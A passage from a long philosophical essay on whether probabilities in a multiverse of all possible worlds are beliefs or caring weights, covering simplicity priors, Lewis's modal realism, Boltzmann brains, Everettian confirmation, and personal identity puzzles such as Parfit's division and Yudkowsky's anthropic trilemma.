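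The teapot believer also wouldn't behave normally. He would pay $99 for a ticket that returns $100 if a space probe finds the teapot. Other people can predict that he will lose his money in worlds they care about, although they can't show that his weights are inconsistent. Matolcsi considers someone similar who thinks that only worlds with a teapot in the asteroid belt matter. Matolcsi would advise this person to read more philosophy, meditate a little and play with a toddler, and then ask again whether the teapot makes any difference. If the person still thought it did, Matolcsi would have no further argument.

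In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi admits that a version of Kokotajlo's worry applies to his own approach, since he could keep adjusting his weights until a puzzle has the answer he wants. He thinks a philosophical theory should be flexible enough to leave room for people's intuitions, but should also lead to conclusions its author didn't start with. He proposes to test his approach by having other people apply it to new puzzles and seeing whether they agree with him.

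### Where the preference could have come from

If the weights are values, we should be able to explain how people came to have them. One commenter asked Garrabrant whether evolution had equipped our minds to care about all possible worlds according to their simplicity, and if so, whether monkeys, fish or bacteria already did. The commenter thought it more likely that living things are adapted to their own environment. Evolution is a little like a learner that has absorbed a lot of information about one world, so producing minds that start again from a weighting over all possible worlds would be inefficient.

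Garrabrant replied that evolution gives minds a preference for simplicity in worlds where favoring simplicity works, including worlds where it works for a long time and then fails. In a sense, even bacteria assume that chemistry will stay the same. His preferences about worlds that don't contain him don't affect his decisions, so they give him no evolutionary disadvantage.

That explains why natural selection would not remove such preferences, but not how they arose. They might be a by-product of a liking for simple models. The commenter who separated caring about physics from caring about people suggested that our ancestors benefited from this liking, because simple models are easier to remember and reason with, and that mathematicians have extended it to abstract things. This could explain why B finds the Game of Life beautiful, but it is a less convincing explanation of why B should care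 more about the welfare of creatures who live there.

In the comments on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, the reader who proposed a "wishful thinking" prior had also asked Dai why simple worlds deserve special attention at all. There are infinitely many worlds where this commenter gets everything they want, and infinitely many where people succeed in proportion to how much of their skin they cover with red paint. The commenter used to favour simple worlds because doing so works, but had assumed that there was only one real world and that it was simple.

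Dai doubted that anyone starts with a wishful-thinking prior and has to be argued out of it. According to Dai, part of the brain rewards people for expecting pleasant things, even when they reason badly to get there. On this account, wishful thinkers have much the same weights as other people but make mistakes in working out what follows from them. This is plausible, and it may explain why nobody buys red paint. But it doesn't show that people care about simplicity in particular, since many other weightings also favour worlds where familiar patterns continue.

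### Doubts about simplicity as the standard

Dai later came to doubt that simplicity is the right standard. In a 2014 comment on Fallenstein's post, Dai pointed out that the original argument for the universal prior was only that it is not too different from the correct prior, whatever that is, as long as some computer program can calculate the correct one.

Dai thought something similar might be true of caring. A brain contains a finite amount of information, so its caring can depart only so far from a universal prior. Suppose a program of k bits can calculate how much a person cares about each world. The universal prior then gives every world at least roughly 1/2ᵏ as much weight as the person does. An agent that uses this prior may therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it has the wrong values. But k could be enormous for a human brain, which would make the guarantee very weak.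 The guarantee also sets only a minimum weight for each world, so the universal prior can still give a great deal of weight to worlds the person cares nothing about.

Dai considered it just as plausible that we have, or should have, a quite different pattern of caring, and that the universal prior distracts us from finding it. Human beings do not have a built-in list of values. Dai thought we would first need to understand what it means to say that such beings have, or should have, certain values.

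Matolcsi goes further and gives only about 0.1 per cent of his caring to weightings based on mathematical simplicity, though he says he more or less made this number up. He trained as a mathematician and finds simplicity attractive, but he thinks it has no special claim to determine the weights. He could instead rank all worlds by how dramatic they are, and give 1/2 of the weight to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. These weights also add up to 1. He could do the same with beauty, or with how easy it is for a world's inhabitants to discover the truth.

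He also thinks it is "cheating" to choose simplicity weights before seeing any evidence, because they appeal mainly to people who already know that physics experiments have revealed simple laws. He imagines a voice from a burning bush announcing that this is the most just and merciful of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and explaining convincingly why it contains evil. It would be odd to walk away because one had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. Matolcsi still expects to behave much as other people do, because someone who never sees a dragon probably has little influence over the worlds that are full of them.

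### When the total is infinite

Simplicity weights don't guarantee that an agent can add up the value of all worlds, because the values may grow faster than the weights shrink, as they did in Matolcsi's universes with 4ⁿ planets. They can also grow much faster than that, because some huge numbers have short descriptions. The number 10^(10^100) takes only a few symbols to write, so a world with that many happy people might need only a thousand bits more than ours. The extra bits divide its weight by about 10³⁰¹, but its population is greater than ours by a far larger factor. Slightly longer descriptions give far larger populations still, so the total grows without limit as the agent adds more of these worlds. If some of them are happy and others are miserable, the result again depends on the order in which the agent adds them up.

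Steeper weights would not solve this. If a computer can calculate the weight from the length of the description, there are always short programs that generate populations large enough to outweigh it. Garrabrant avoids the problem by assuming that values are bounded, but this can make each life count for less in a larger universe. In a forum debate about unbounded values, one participant compared two equally simple universes, of sizes 10²⁰ and 10³⁰, and guessed that the larger might matter at most twice as much. If size means population, each person in the larger universe then counts for no more than one five-billionth as much as a person in the smaller one. The participant accepted that lives count for less in larger universes, but another found this counterintuitive. It raises the same question of fairness as before, except that now people in larger populations lose out.

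The tape count covers only worlds that a program can generate, and Garrabrant believes in a multiverse that may be much larger. He says that the collection of all mathematical structures is too big even to be a set, the kind of collection to which mathematicians normally assign a measure. So caring equally about all tapes could give no weight to most of the multiverse he believes in.

Impossible worlds, such as a world in which 2 = 3, are a less clear case. A commenter in another discussion had always given such worlds a probability of zero. The commenter worried that if probabilities are really caring weights, then 2 = 3 would be impossible only because nobody cares about the worlds where it is true, and that people in those worlds could say the same about ours.

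Garrabrant's view does not imply this. He cares about mathematical structures, and no structure makes 2 equal to 3 if the symbols have their usual meanings. So whatever an agent prefers, there is nobody in a world where 2 equals 3 to care about. An agent may still need to reason about impossibilities when it compares its options, but it can do this without caring about anyone in an impossible world.

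Demski asked Garrabrant about a harder case, the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. The usual axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute it. It is true in some structures and false in others, so Garrabrant can give weight to both kinds. Demski suspected that this did not fully answer the question of whether some mathematical truths go beyond what anyone can prove.

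People often cannot tell whether a world is possible. As a commenter on Dai's post said, many things seem possible only because we haven't worked out all their consequences. Someone might care about the inhabitants of a world for years and then learn from a proof that its laws contradict one another. Until then, she has to multiply the weight she would give the world by her confidence that its laws are consistent, and that confidence is a belief.

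## Why the world looks orderly, and whether evidence can still count

Many possible worlds match ours in every detail up to this moment and then stop being orderly. In one of Benya Fallenstein's examples, purple pumpkins are about to fall from the sky. In another, white noise is about to replace the light that reaches us from outside our galaxy. If all possible worlds are real, the people in these two have the same memories and plans as we do. It is hard to see why we should expect our world to stay orderly when theirs will not, or why nothing like this has happened to us already.

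Fallenstein points out that orderly experiences have to happen to somebody too, so having them is consistent with the hypothesis. One reader objected that few complicated worlds look simple, so we should still be enormously surprised to see so much order.

### Counting the people who are about to be wrong

Several philosophers used this problem to argue against Lewis. *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning* (Gómez-Torrente 2022) sets out the version that Peter Forrest published in 1982. Forrest's argument concerns particles that ordinary matter produces but that affect nothing, including our minds. We don't believe in such particles because, by Occam's razor, we shouldn't assume more than we need. But for each world that looks like ours and lacks them, infinitely many look the same and contain some, in different numbers and places. If all these worlds are real, Forrest argued, we almost certainly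 live in one that has the particles. Since it is reasonable to reject the particles, he concluded that modal realism is false. Holly Thomas (1993) argued more simply that if many real people reason as we do and are wrong about the future, we can't rely on our reasoning either. Lewis mentions that George Schlesinger, Adams and Smart also raised the objection.

Lewis discussed it in a section of *On the Plurality of Worlds* called "A Road to Scepticism?". His reply to Forrest depends on how many worlds there are. Suppose we can describe a world just by saying which points in space and time contain matter. There are as many such points as there are points on a line, and each can be full or empty, so the number of worlds is 2 raised to the number of points, called beth-two. This is more than the number of points on a line, and Lewis saw no clear need for any larger number.

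Gómez-Torrente shows that there are beth-two orderly worlds and beth-two misleading ones, so neither kind outnumbers the other. In an orderly world with as much empty space as ours, Forrest's particles could occupy any selection of the empty points. There are beth-two selections, and people in all the resulting worlds can predict the future as well as people in the original one. Adding particles in the same way to a world that matches ours until tomorrow and then departs from its past regularities gives beth-two misleading worlds.

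Lewis allowed that there might be another way to compare the two kinds. There are as many prime numbers as whole numbers, for example, but the share of primes among the first n whole numbers shrinks towards zero as n grows. This comparison uses the natural order of the numbers, and Lewis knew of no natural order for possible worlds. Physicists who study multiverses do have an order to use, because some process produces the universes and they can count the ones that appear before a given time.

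Equal numbers may suggest even odds. If half of the people with our memories are about to see the laws of nature fail, perhaps we should be only 50% confident of seeing another sunrise. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog drew a similar conclusion about Tegmark's multiverse in a 2025 reply to Scott Alexander. Alexander had argued that this multiverse defeats most arguments for God's existence, and he quotes the reply in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an endless row of galaxies, each with ten billion people who are right about their world and one who is deceived. If the deceived people moved closer together, every galaxy could have 100 trillion of them and only ten billion others. The blogger concludes that the rarity of deceived people is no comfort if there are infinitely many of them.

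Alexander answers with an example about the tallest person in the world. If there are infinitely many worlds, there are as many people who are the tallest in their world as people who are not. If equal numbers meant even odds, each of us would have a one in two chance of being the tallest. The same would be true of being the richest or the ugliest. With ten such distinctions, each of us would have only about a one in a thousand chance of having none of them, but nearly everybody has none.

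This seems to refute the step from equal numbers to even odds. It also means that Lewis's counting defeats Forrest's argument but gives him no reason to expect order. Gómez-Torrente reads Lewis as choosing, with "confident hope", to keep the usual standards of reasoning, because nothing forces him to give them up and doing so would upset the rest of his beliefs.

Schwarz, in *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives*, suggests that Lewis might not need to count how many people live in orderly worlds and how many in misleading ones. Everyone agrees that there could be people who reason well and get the laws of nature wrong, just as there could be brains in vats. Lewis only adds that such people are real. This is a good reply if we already have some reason to think that our world is not one of the misleading ones. But Schwarz notes that Lewis himself used an argument of the same form as the sceptical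 one when he said that if only one world were actual, we would be remarkably lucky to be in it, because the great majority of people live in other worlds. Lewis can reasonably accept his own argument and reject the sceptical one, because the people in a single world are a tiny minority by any count, whereas people in orderly worlds are as numerous as people in misleading ones.

Simon Friederich (2021) thinks that a theory of many universes should imply that observers like us are typical. Lewis's theory fails this test because, in his plurality of worlds, people with accurate memories don't outnumber people who came into existence a second ago with false ones. Gómez-Torrente replies that the test applies to physics, where nobody knows the proportions beforehand and we can use our own case to choose between theories, whereas we already know that the numbers are equal across possible worlds.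 This reply may save modal realism from Friederich's test, but it won't help someone decide whether to trust her memories.

### Are most observers Boltzmann brains?

The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga raised a related objection to Alexander. Even a universe without stars will very occasionally produce a Boltzmann brain. He argued that universes that allow ordinary life are so rare that these brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers in the multiverse. Most of the brains would have jumbled experiences, so our orderly experience is evidence against the hypothesis that all possible universes exist.

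Alexander answers with a rough calculation. By one estimate, a universe like ours produces a Boltzmann brain every 10⁵⁰⁰ years. Our universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, so the chance that it has produced one so far is about 1 in 10⁴⁹⁰. If one universe in 10²²⁹ has the right constants for life, and each of these has 10¹⁰ ordinary observers, then there is on average one ordinary observer for every 10²¹⁹ universes. There is only one Boltzmann brain for every 10⁴⁹⁰ universes, so ordinary observers are 10²⁷¹ times as common. Alexander calls both estimates "extremely made up". The calculation also leaves out the endless time after the stars have burned out, but he replies that the Boltzmann brains of that period are a problem even for people who believe in only one universe.

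Alexander's solution to all these puzzles is to order the universes by simplicity and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. He thinks anyone who believes in infinitely many observers, including Bentham's Bulldog, needs some such weighting, so it isn't a special exception for Tegmark. But the example of the tallest person doesn't show that the weights should favour simplicity. A weighting that favoured worlds where everything turns to jelly tomorrow could also give each of us a one in ten billion chance of being the tallest. Alexander also grants that nobody has quite solved how to measure simplicity without choosing a programming language.

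### Finding out which world one is in

On the second of Dai's four readings, probability measures a person's confidence about which real world they are in. A participant in the forum thread *what does probability really mean* (2022) holds this view and believes in Tegmark's multiverse, assuming that each person is in only one possible world. Learning something then means narrowing down which world that is. Someone who sees a coin land heads can rule out the worlds in which a person with her memories sees tails.

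This explains how evidence can tell us about the past, but no evidence can rule out worlds that have matched ours until now. One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* hoped that memories could help. The reader had tried wishing for things when younger, and it had never worked. All the reader's memories came from a world that behaved as simplicity weights would lead us to expect, which seemed to be evidence that it would continue to do so. But people in the world with the pumpkins have the same memories. More than 250 years ago, David Hume argued that past sunrises don't make tomorrow's sunrise likely unless we assume that the future will resemble the past. To predict the future from memories, the reader needs weights that favour worlds where familiar patterns continue.

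### Preparing for order

Garrabrant's speaker A asks why we seem to live in a simple world if simple worlds are no more real than others, and suggests that this would be extremely unlikely. B answers that "unlikely" has no meaning without a measure over worlds, and B denies that there is one. B admits that the view "gets a little bit fuzzy" at this point.

If B is right, our past good luck needs no explanation, but B can't explain it either. Someone who accepts an objective measure could say that most observers, by weight, see a simple world. On B, one can say only that simple worlds matter more, which gives a reason to act in certain ways but doesn't explain what anyone has seen.

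B does better with the future. Suppose that a world where pumpkins fall this afternoon takes 50 more bits to describe than one where they don't. Its weight is then about a million-billionth of the other's. A $20 helmet would save B's life in the world where pumpkins fall. If we value B's life at $10 million, that protection is worth less than a hundred-millionth of a dollar by B's weights, so B doesn't buy the helmet.

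Does this amount to expecting an ordinary afternoon? It can at least account for what people say when someone asks them to make a prediction. One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* thought that Dai had confused having accurate beliefs with getting what one wants. The reply was that we can treat the first as a case of the second, and it mentioned scoring rules, which reward people for accurate forecasts. For example, suppose that a lamp will turn red or green, and someone has to state a number p for how strongly she expects red. She pays (1 − p)² dollars if it turns red and p² dollars if it turns green. If she gives the red worlds 0.7 of her caring and the green worlds 0.3, the weighted cost is

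0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p².

Her squared error, averaged using her caring weights, is 0.25 if she says 0.5 or 0.9, and is lowest, at 0.21, if she says 0.7. Her best forecast therefore equals her caring weight. The calculation doesn't explain the feeling of expectation, such as what the patient feels in the dentist's chair.

Fallenstein finds one consequence of the caring view unsettling. Even if physicists discovered a very short rule that fit every experiment, this would not prove that running the rule from the beginning would produce those physicists. Imagine a world like ours except that something intervened long ago to stop orchids from evolving. Its physicists would do the same experiments, find the same rule, and assume that it generates their world. But the rule would generate a world with orchids and without those physicists. Our own world could contain such an intervention without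 our knowing.

Fallenstein thinks it very unlikely, before looking at any evidence, that a given orderly-looking world comes from a simple description, but that everyone should act as if theirs does, because the people for whom this is true live in the worlds that matter most. A reader asked how anything could be "unlikely" if everything happens somewhere. Fallenstein answered that the uncertainty is about mathematics. We don't know whether the Earth as it was in early 2014 can be picked out by a program of at most 10 kilobytes and another 10 kilobytes of instructions for finding a place in what the program generates. Whether such a pair exists doesn't depend on which worlds are real.

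### Do past frequencies mean anything?

Another reader asked Dai whether statistical regularities mean anything if probabilities are only a measure of caring. This reader's coin tosses, for example, had come up heads about half the time.

Suppose Ellen cares equally about two groups of worlds. In the first, a coin is fair, and she divides her caring equally between heads and tails at every toss. In the second, the coin is bent, and she gives heads three quarters of her caring at every toss. She then sees nine heads followed by one tail.

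| | Starting weight | Share in which she sees this record | Weight of those worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair coin** | 1/2 | 1/1,024 | 0.0005 |
| **Bent coin** | 1/2 | about 1/53 | 0.0094 |

Someone now offers her a bet on the next toss that pays $3 on heads and costs $6 on tails. Her answer makes a difference only in worlds where she has seen this record, and worlds with the bent coin make up about 95 per cent of the weight of those worlds. Heads on the next toss therefore has a weight of 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.74, and the bet is worth about $0.64 to her. Before the first toss, heads had a weight of 0.625 and the same bet was worth −$0.375, so the record has changed her best choice from refusing the bet to accepting it.

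Her caring weights haven't changed. She still cares as much about the worlds where the coin landed differently, but nothing she says now will affect them. If she divides the weights of the worlds she can still affect by their total, she gets the same numbers that Bayes' rule gives for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gave to the evidence, then divides by the total. Rescaling the weights doesn't change which act is best, so she can use Bayes' rule as a shortcut. Garrabrant likewise says that he does not update, but that his method gives the normal results. The shortcut fails only when her choice affects worlds with a different record, as in counterfactual mugging.

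But Ellen can use the record of past tosses as evidence about future ones only because her weights connect the two. Suppose Frank gives equal weight to every possible sequence of tosses. After nine heads in a row, half of the remaining weight is on sequences where the next toss is heads and half on sequences where it is tails. Even after a million heads in a row, he would still bet at even odds. The same would be true if Frank believed in only one world and these numbers were his probabilities, so the problem is not specific to caring weights. As with Bigfoot in the next room, though, Garrabrant can object to Frank's weights only on the basis of his own preferences.

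A physicist among Alexander's readers also worried that if people in 1650 had believed that every consistent universe exists, they would never have looked for Newton's law of gravity. They could have said that the Earth moves in an ellipse because this is consistent and we would be dead otherwise. Alexander replies that people who favour simple laws would have kept looking. The law of ellipses would have been long, because it would have had to define "Earth" and "Sun" exactly, and a single law that explains both orbits and tides is simpler than two separate ones. Someone who cares most about simple worlds has the same reason to look for such a law, since she can use it to identify which of the worlds she might affect matter most to her.

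### The collider

Kokotajlo used a thought experiment to show how he thought the caring view would undermine science. Suppose mathematicians can calculate, at least roughly, what each way of measuring simplicity predicts. Society is divided over which of two measures to use, and they predict different results from a huge new particle collider. He told Garrabrant that, on the caring view, this is only an ethical disagreement, and running the experiment can't resolve it. The losing side will say that they apparently live in a more complicated world than they would have liked, but that they never made a prediction and so haven't been proved wrong.

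Suppose the Reds give 0.99 of their caring to worlds where the collider finds a new particle, and the Blues give those worlds only 0.01. If the collider finds the particle, both sides can then affect only worlds where this happened, so they will agree about whatever depends on the particle alone. The Blues will have prepared badly for these worlds, but they accepted that risk because they cared so little about them.

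Grace, who has no firm view on simplicity, has split her caring equally between the two weightings. The worlds that contain the particle have a weight of 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 from the Reds' half and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 from the Blues' half. So 99 per cent of the weight of the worlds she can still affect comes from the Reds' half, and she will mostly follow the Reds' forecasts in the next experiment. She has learned only where she can make a difference, though she behaves as if she had learned that the Reds were right. The result gives a committed Blue no reason to adopt the Reds' weights.

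A committed Blue who believed in one world could also update on evidence without ever replacing his starting probabilities. But he would have to admit that both sides were trying to predict the same fact, and that the Reds gave it a much higher probability. If the weights are preferences, there is no such fact, because the collider finds the particle in some worlds and not in others. Kokotajlo is therefore right that no experiment could refute the Blues. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks experiments show who was right, though people with similar weights would rarely notice it.

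### Evidence for a theory on which everything happens

Everett's quantum theory faces a version of the same problem. Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, separates the question of how to act if every result occurs from the question of why anyone should believe the theory. Physicists accept quantum mechanics largely because the frequencies they observe in repeated experiments roughly match the chances the theory predicts. The many-worlds interpretation implies that there are also branches where the frequencies don't match. These branches have low weight, but they are real, and it is not obvious why finding oneself in a high-weight branch should support the theory.

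Greaves argues that if branch weights are the right guide to action, they are also the right guide to weighing evidence. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 1/2 to a many-worlds theory, on which "up" has a branch weight of 0.9, and 1/2 to a single-world theory, on which "up" has a chance of 0.5. On Greaves's approach, Alice treats the branch weight as she would a chance. If she sees "up", her probability for the many-worlds theory rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64 per cent.

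The many-worlds theory predicts with certainty both that somebody will see "up" and that somebody will see "down", so it would be a mistake for Alice to ask only whether each theory predicted that somebody would see "up".

| Probability of the many-worlds theory | After "up" | After "down" |
|---|---|---|
| **Using branch weights** | 64% | 17% |
| **Asking whether somebody sees the result** | 67% | 67% |

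Under the second rule, Alice would become more confident in many worlds whatever she saw, and she could know this before looking. Greaves rejects an updating rule that would "create havoc" and argues that the usual reasons for following Bayes' rule support using the weights. Her approach is based on comparing theories that give weights to branches with theories that give chances to outcomes, a comparison she credits the philosopher Wayne Myrvold with stressing.

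Greaves's solution depends on what Alice treats as the possible outcomes of a choice. Greaves counts each branch as a separate outcome with its own value. One could instead say that Alice is uncertain only about which theory is true and where she is now, and that the whole branching future is a single outcome. Greaves thinks the Everett interpretation would be "sunk" if this second approach were the only defensible one, because Alice could value the whole pattern of branches in any way she liked. Price's objection to Deutsch and Wallace was that rationality allows her to do this.

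Greaves also quotes Baker, who asked how an experiment could confirm a theory whose predictions are instructions about how much to care. If rationality requires everyone to follow the branch weights, Greaves has a good answer, because everyone must then draw the same conclusion from the same data. If the weights are a matter of taste, people can draw different conclusions. Someone who cares equally about the two branches would assign "up" a weight of 0.5 under both theories, so no result would change her confidence in either. The problem is worse for Tegmark's multiverse without a measure than for Everett's theory, because it has no weights to compare with the data. Whether our observations support it would depend on what each person cares about.

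### Starting from the observer

A few writers have tried to explain order by showing that almost any observer would see something like our physics. Standish's derivation of the Schrödinger equation is one such attempt, but it assumed the complex numbers that Demski wanted explained. Demski also knew of a derivation of quantum logic (the rules for combining statements about quantum systems) from the logic of self-reference, but he counted it as only very weak evidence that we are observers somewhere in mathematics.

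The physicist Markus Müller proves a more general result in *Law without law*. He postulates that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what an observer will see next. It follows that, in the long run, it will almost certainly look to the observer as if there were an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. Falling pumpkins remain possible but very improbable.

The postulate already favours simple continuations, so the proof doesn't show that order would appear whatever the weights were. Garrabrant could use the same mathematics with caring weights in place of chances. It would then show that someone who cares about continuations according to their simplicity gives nearly all her weight to lawful ones, but it wouldn't explain why she should care in that way. The postulate also assumes that each observer has one next experience. In a multiverse, many different beings, including some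 who see pumpkins, will remember being that observer a moment ago.

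## Which future beings count as oneself?

Hannah is looking out of her window. If every possible world is real, then a second from now many beings will remember this moment, and they will not all see the same thing. Hannah may want to know what will happen to her, but the question has no single answer unless one of these beings has a better claim than the others to be Hannah.

Hannah can make some decisions without knowing which future beings count as herself. A person who cares equally about everyone can judge how good a world is without knowing which of its inhabitants she is. But Hannah also wants to avoid toothache, so how good a world is for her depends on which inhabitant she is and whether that person has toothache. Garrabrant accepts that "what will happen to me?" has no single answer and aims only to steer the future self who lives in a simple world. This still assumes that he can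 tell which beings are his future selves.

### Only people in one's own world

On Lewis's view, the question has a single answer. The being who remembers Hannah's morning and is about to see purple pumpkins is only a counterpart, who had a morning of her own. Hannah will see whatever happens in her own world, but she doesn't know which world that is. This fits how people usually look after themselves. Hannah brushes her teeth because neglecting them would give her toothache later, and nothing she does can damage a counterpart's teeth.

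A selfish person who accepts this view, however, has no use for caring weights. She cares only about what happens to her, not to her counterparts, however simple their worlds are. To decide whether to buy a helmet against falling pumpkins, she needs to know how likely it is that pumpkins fall in her own world. Her weights would then have to be beliefs about which world she is in, and in a measureless multiverse nothing objective supports one set of such beliefs over another.

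### Division

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people attach too much importance to identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Both people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be just one of them, since neither has a better claim. He can't be both, because they would then be the same person, yet one could be in Paris while the other was in Rome. So it seems that he is neither. Yet if only one half had survived, he would have regarded the resulting person as himself, and it would be strange to think that he died because the other half survived too.

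Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called Relation R, not identity. The lecture notes *Can you be selfish without a self?* define it as psychological connectedness and continuity, which come in degrees. Connections include memories and intentions, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of connections. A person can stand in this relation to two people at once.

Another set of notes, *Never forget where you came from*, sets out what Parfit thought followed for ethics. We also share memories and feelings with other people, so whatever justifies special concern for our own futures should justify a somewhat similar concern for theirs. Parfit accepted that evolution favors special concern for one's own future, since animals without it would be more likely to die before breeding, but he thought this was neutral on whether the concern is justified.

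Parfit's argument applies naturally to quantum branches, which grow out of one person, but its implications for separate possible worlds are less clear. The being who is about to see pumpkins has the same memories as Hannah, but events in her own past caused them, not events in Hannah's life. If Relation R requires a causal link, all of Hannah's successors are in Hannah's world, as Lewis thought.

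The forum post *The Fuzzy Pattern Theory of Identity* drops this requirement. It proposes that any arrangement of matter is "me" to the extent that it resembles me now in the ways I now value. An Olympic athlete who values his body highly would therefore lose more of his identity through an injury than most people would. A perfect copy of me is also me, however it came about, until it changes significantly. On this view, beings in other worlds can be Hannah too.

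One reader of the post described a choice that depends on who is right. A man stranded on Mars has $100,000 in the bank on Earth. He can spend it on a rescue mission with a 10 per cent chance of success, or on a machine that makes a copy of him on Earth and leaves the original on Mars. He should choose the machine if he has an even chance of waking up as the copy, and the rescue if he has no chance of that. Asking people who have used the machine wouldn't help, because the copy would always say it had worked and the original would always say it hadn't. Parfit would say there is no further fact about which of them the man will be, and that he has to decide how much he values having a copy of himself on Earth.

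### Starting from whom one cares about

In *Asymmetric Personal Identity*, the philosopher Theodore Sider considers a test for identity on which, if you will be some future person, what is good for that person should be good for you now. Suppose Daytime Mitty doesn't know what happens at night, when Nighttime Mitty fights crime. Nighttime Mitty's exploits seem to be no good to Daytime Mitty, so the test implies that Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty.

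The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong went further in a 2011 forum post and proposed defining our future selves as the agents whom we can strongly influence and strongly care about. In one example, Mr Jones is about to be copied and says that both copies will be him, because he cares about both and can influence both. After the copying, he doesn't regard the other copy as himself, because he cares only a little about him and has little control over him. Another Mr Jones cares only about his present experience. He says that he has lived for a minute at most, and offers to sell his future self into slavery for an ice cream if he can have it right now.

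Readers pointed out that this definition makes children their parents' future selves to some degree, and that it would do the same for a slave whose owner was fond of him. Armstrong said he wasn't offering a complete account. According to a comment on *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation*, views of this kind also have the odd result that wanting to live as long as possible becomes a wish for more of certain moments, which one happens to care about for evolutionary reasons.

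Another reader thought the definition served no purpose, because if caring determines who our future selves are, we can't use the notion of a future self to decide whom to care about. We might as well talk only about moments of experience and how much we care about each, just as on Dai's caring reading we talk only about worlds and how much we care about each. But the reader wanted to keep both questions open, because if there were a fact about who our future selves are, we would probably want to care more about those people. The reply was that no such fact would persuade somebody who didn't already care.

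Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, raised a more troubling objection in the comments on his 2009 post *The Anthropic Trilemma*. Even if he firmly resolved to care only about future selves who win the lottery, and to count only them as himself, he would still expect to wake up the next day, see the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. He anticipated the reply that he is judging the plan by his old definition of "I". This reply is consistent, because under the new definition the man with the losing numbers isn't Yudkowsky and the plan hasn't failed, but it wouldn't comfort that man.

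### Sharing a decision procedure

Speaker B's remark about having the power to change a piece of mathematics suggests that a person is a decision procedure, and that whatever runs the procedure is that person. This view is attractive mainly because it includes everything a person's choice settles. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that forecasts the choice by running the same procedure would contain another instance of the person.

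One forum writer distinguished his decision procedure from himself in all his detail, down to the wind on his face. The person described in that detail exists only once and can't control what a predictor did yesterday. But the writer accepted that a procedure simple enough for the predictor to run can control the results everywhere it runs.

This distinction seems right, and it counts against treating the procedure as the self. Millions of people decide whether to take an umbrella by looking at the sky, but they are not one person. A more detailed description of how Hannah decides would exclude these strangers, but enough detail would also exclude Hannah as she will be tomorrow. Another forum writer noted that the right level of detail depends on which agents one wants to coordinate with.

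Now suppose that a drug is about to scramble Hannah's reasoning for an hour, and that a dentist will drill her tooth during that hour without an anaesthetic. The person in the chair won't be running Hannah's decision procedure, but Hannah will still dread the drill. She can use the procedure to identify what she controls, but not which future pains will be hers.

### Copying and merging a lottery winner

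Yudkowsky's puzzle in *The Anthropic Trilemma* is a hard test for all these views. In it, a person who is a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The draw uses a quantum measurement, so every ticket wins in some branch. She pauses herself before the draw. If she wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her and wakes them for ten seconds, long enough to experience winning. It then pauses the copies, merges them into one and restarts that one. The copies can be merged because they have had the same experiences and are still identical. If she loses, the computer just wakes her up.

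If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 while the copies are awake, and losing has a weight of about 1. So she should be 99.9 per cent confident of seeing "You won!" when she opens her eyes. After the merger there is only one winner again, which raises the question of what she should expect to see then.

Yudkowsky considered five answers and was satisfied with none. One is that the trick works, and whoever uses it can be confident of having won for good. Anyone with enough computing power could then steer themselves into lucky branches, though nobody else would notice anything unusual.

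Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that she should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the usual rules of probability. Everyone who has won after five seconds has still won after fifteen, and everyone who has lost has still lost, so the later probability should be

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999,

and not one in a billion.

She could also deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, the present Yudkowsky will no more become the Yudkowsky of five seconds from now than he will become Britney Spears. He objected that a selfish man could then jump off a cliff, knowing that a different person would hit the ground. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, describes living with such a view for many years. She believes her future selves will not be her, but she finds it natural to care for them, and she thanks an earlier self for the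 cup of coffee on her desk. Someone who thinks like Blackmore would refuse to jump because she would care about whoever landed. But Yudkowsky would still have no reason to care more about that person than about Britney Spears.

Perhaps extra copies don't count at all. The forum post *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* gives the argument that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. The post also describes a tension between this view and the many-worlds interpretation. A theory might say that result A is twice as likely as result B because twice as many identical copies of you see A. If extra copies didn't count, you would have no reason to expect A more than B.

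Ignoring copies might not even stop the trick. The computer could show each copy a slightly different scene, so that they were a trillion different people for ten seconds, then make them all forget it before merging them. Something similar happens without computers. *Are You More Real If You're Really Forgetful?* describes two quantum branches that differ only in whether you saw a dog run across your yard yesterday. If you forget such details, it is unclear whether there are two of you or one.

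Yudkowsky observed that the puzzle would not arise if the copies were quantum branches. Splitting a branch into a trillion parts doesn't change the total weight, and neither does merging them, so winning has a weight of one in a billion throughout. He didn't see how to get a similar rule for computers, where the owner can always add more processors.

A person who treats weights as measures of how much she cares can adopt such a rule by dividing her concern for a winner equally among the winner's copies. Nothing requires her to do this, but otherwise she needs another way to weigh the copies.

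### From expectations to trades

In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), Armstrong asked which trades to accept instead of what to expect, and measured value in chocolate bars. Before the draw, his instinct was that a hundred identical futures are worth no more than one, so he wanted his average copy to do well. But once he was one of the copies, he would want chocolate for himself.

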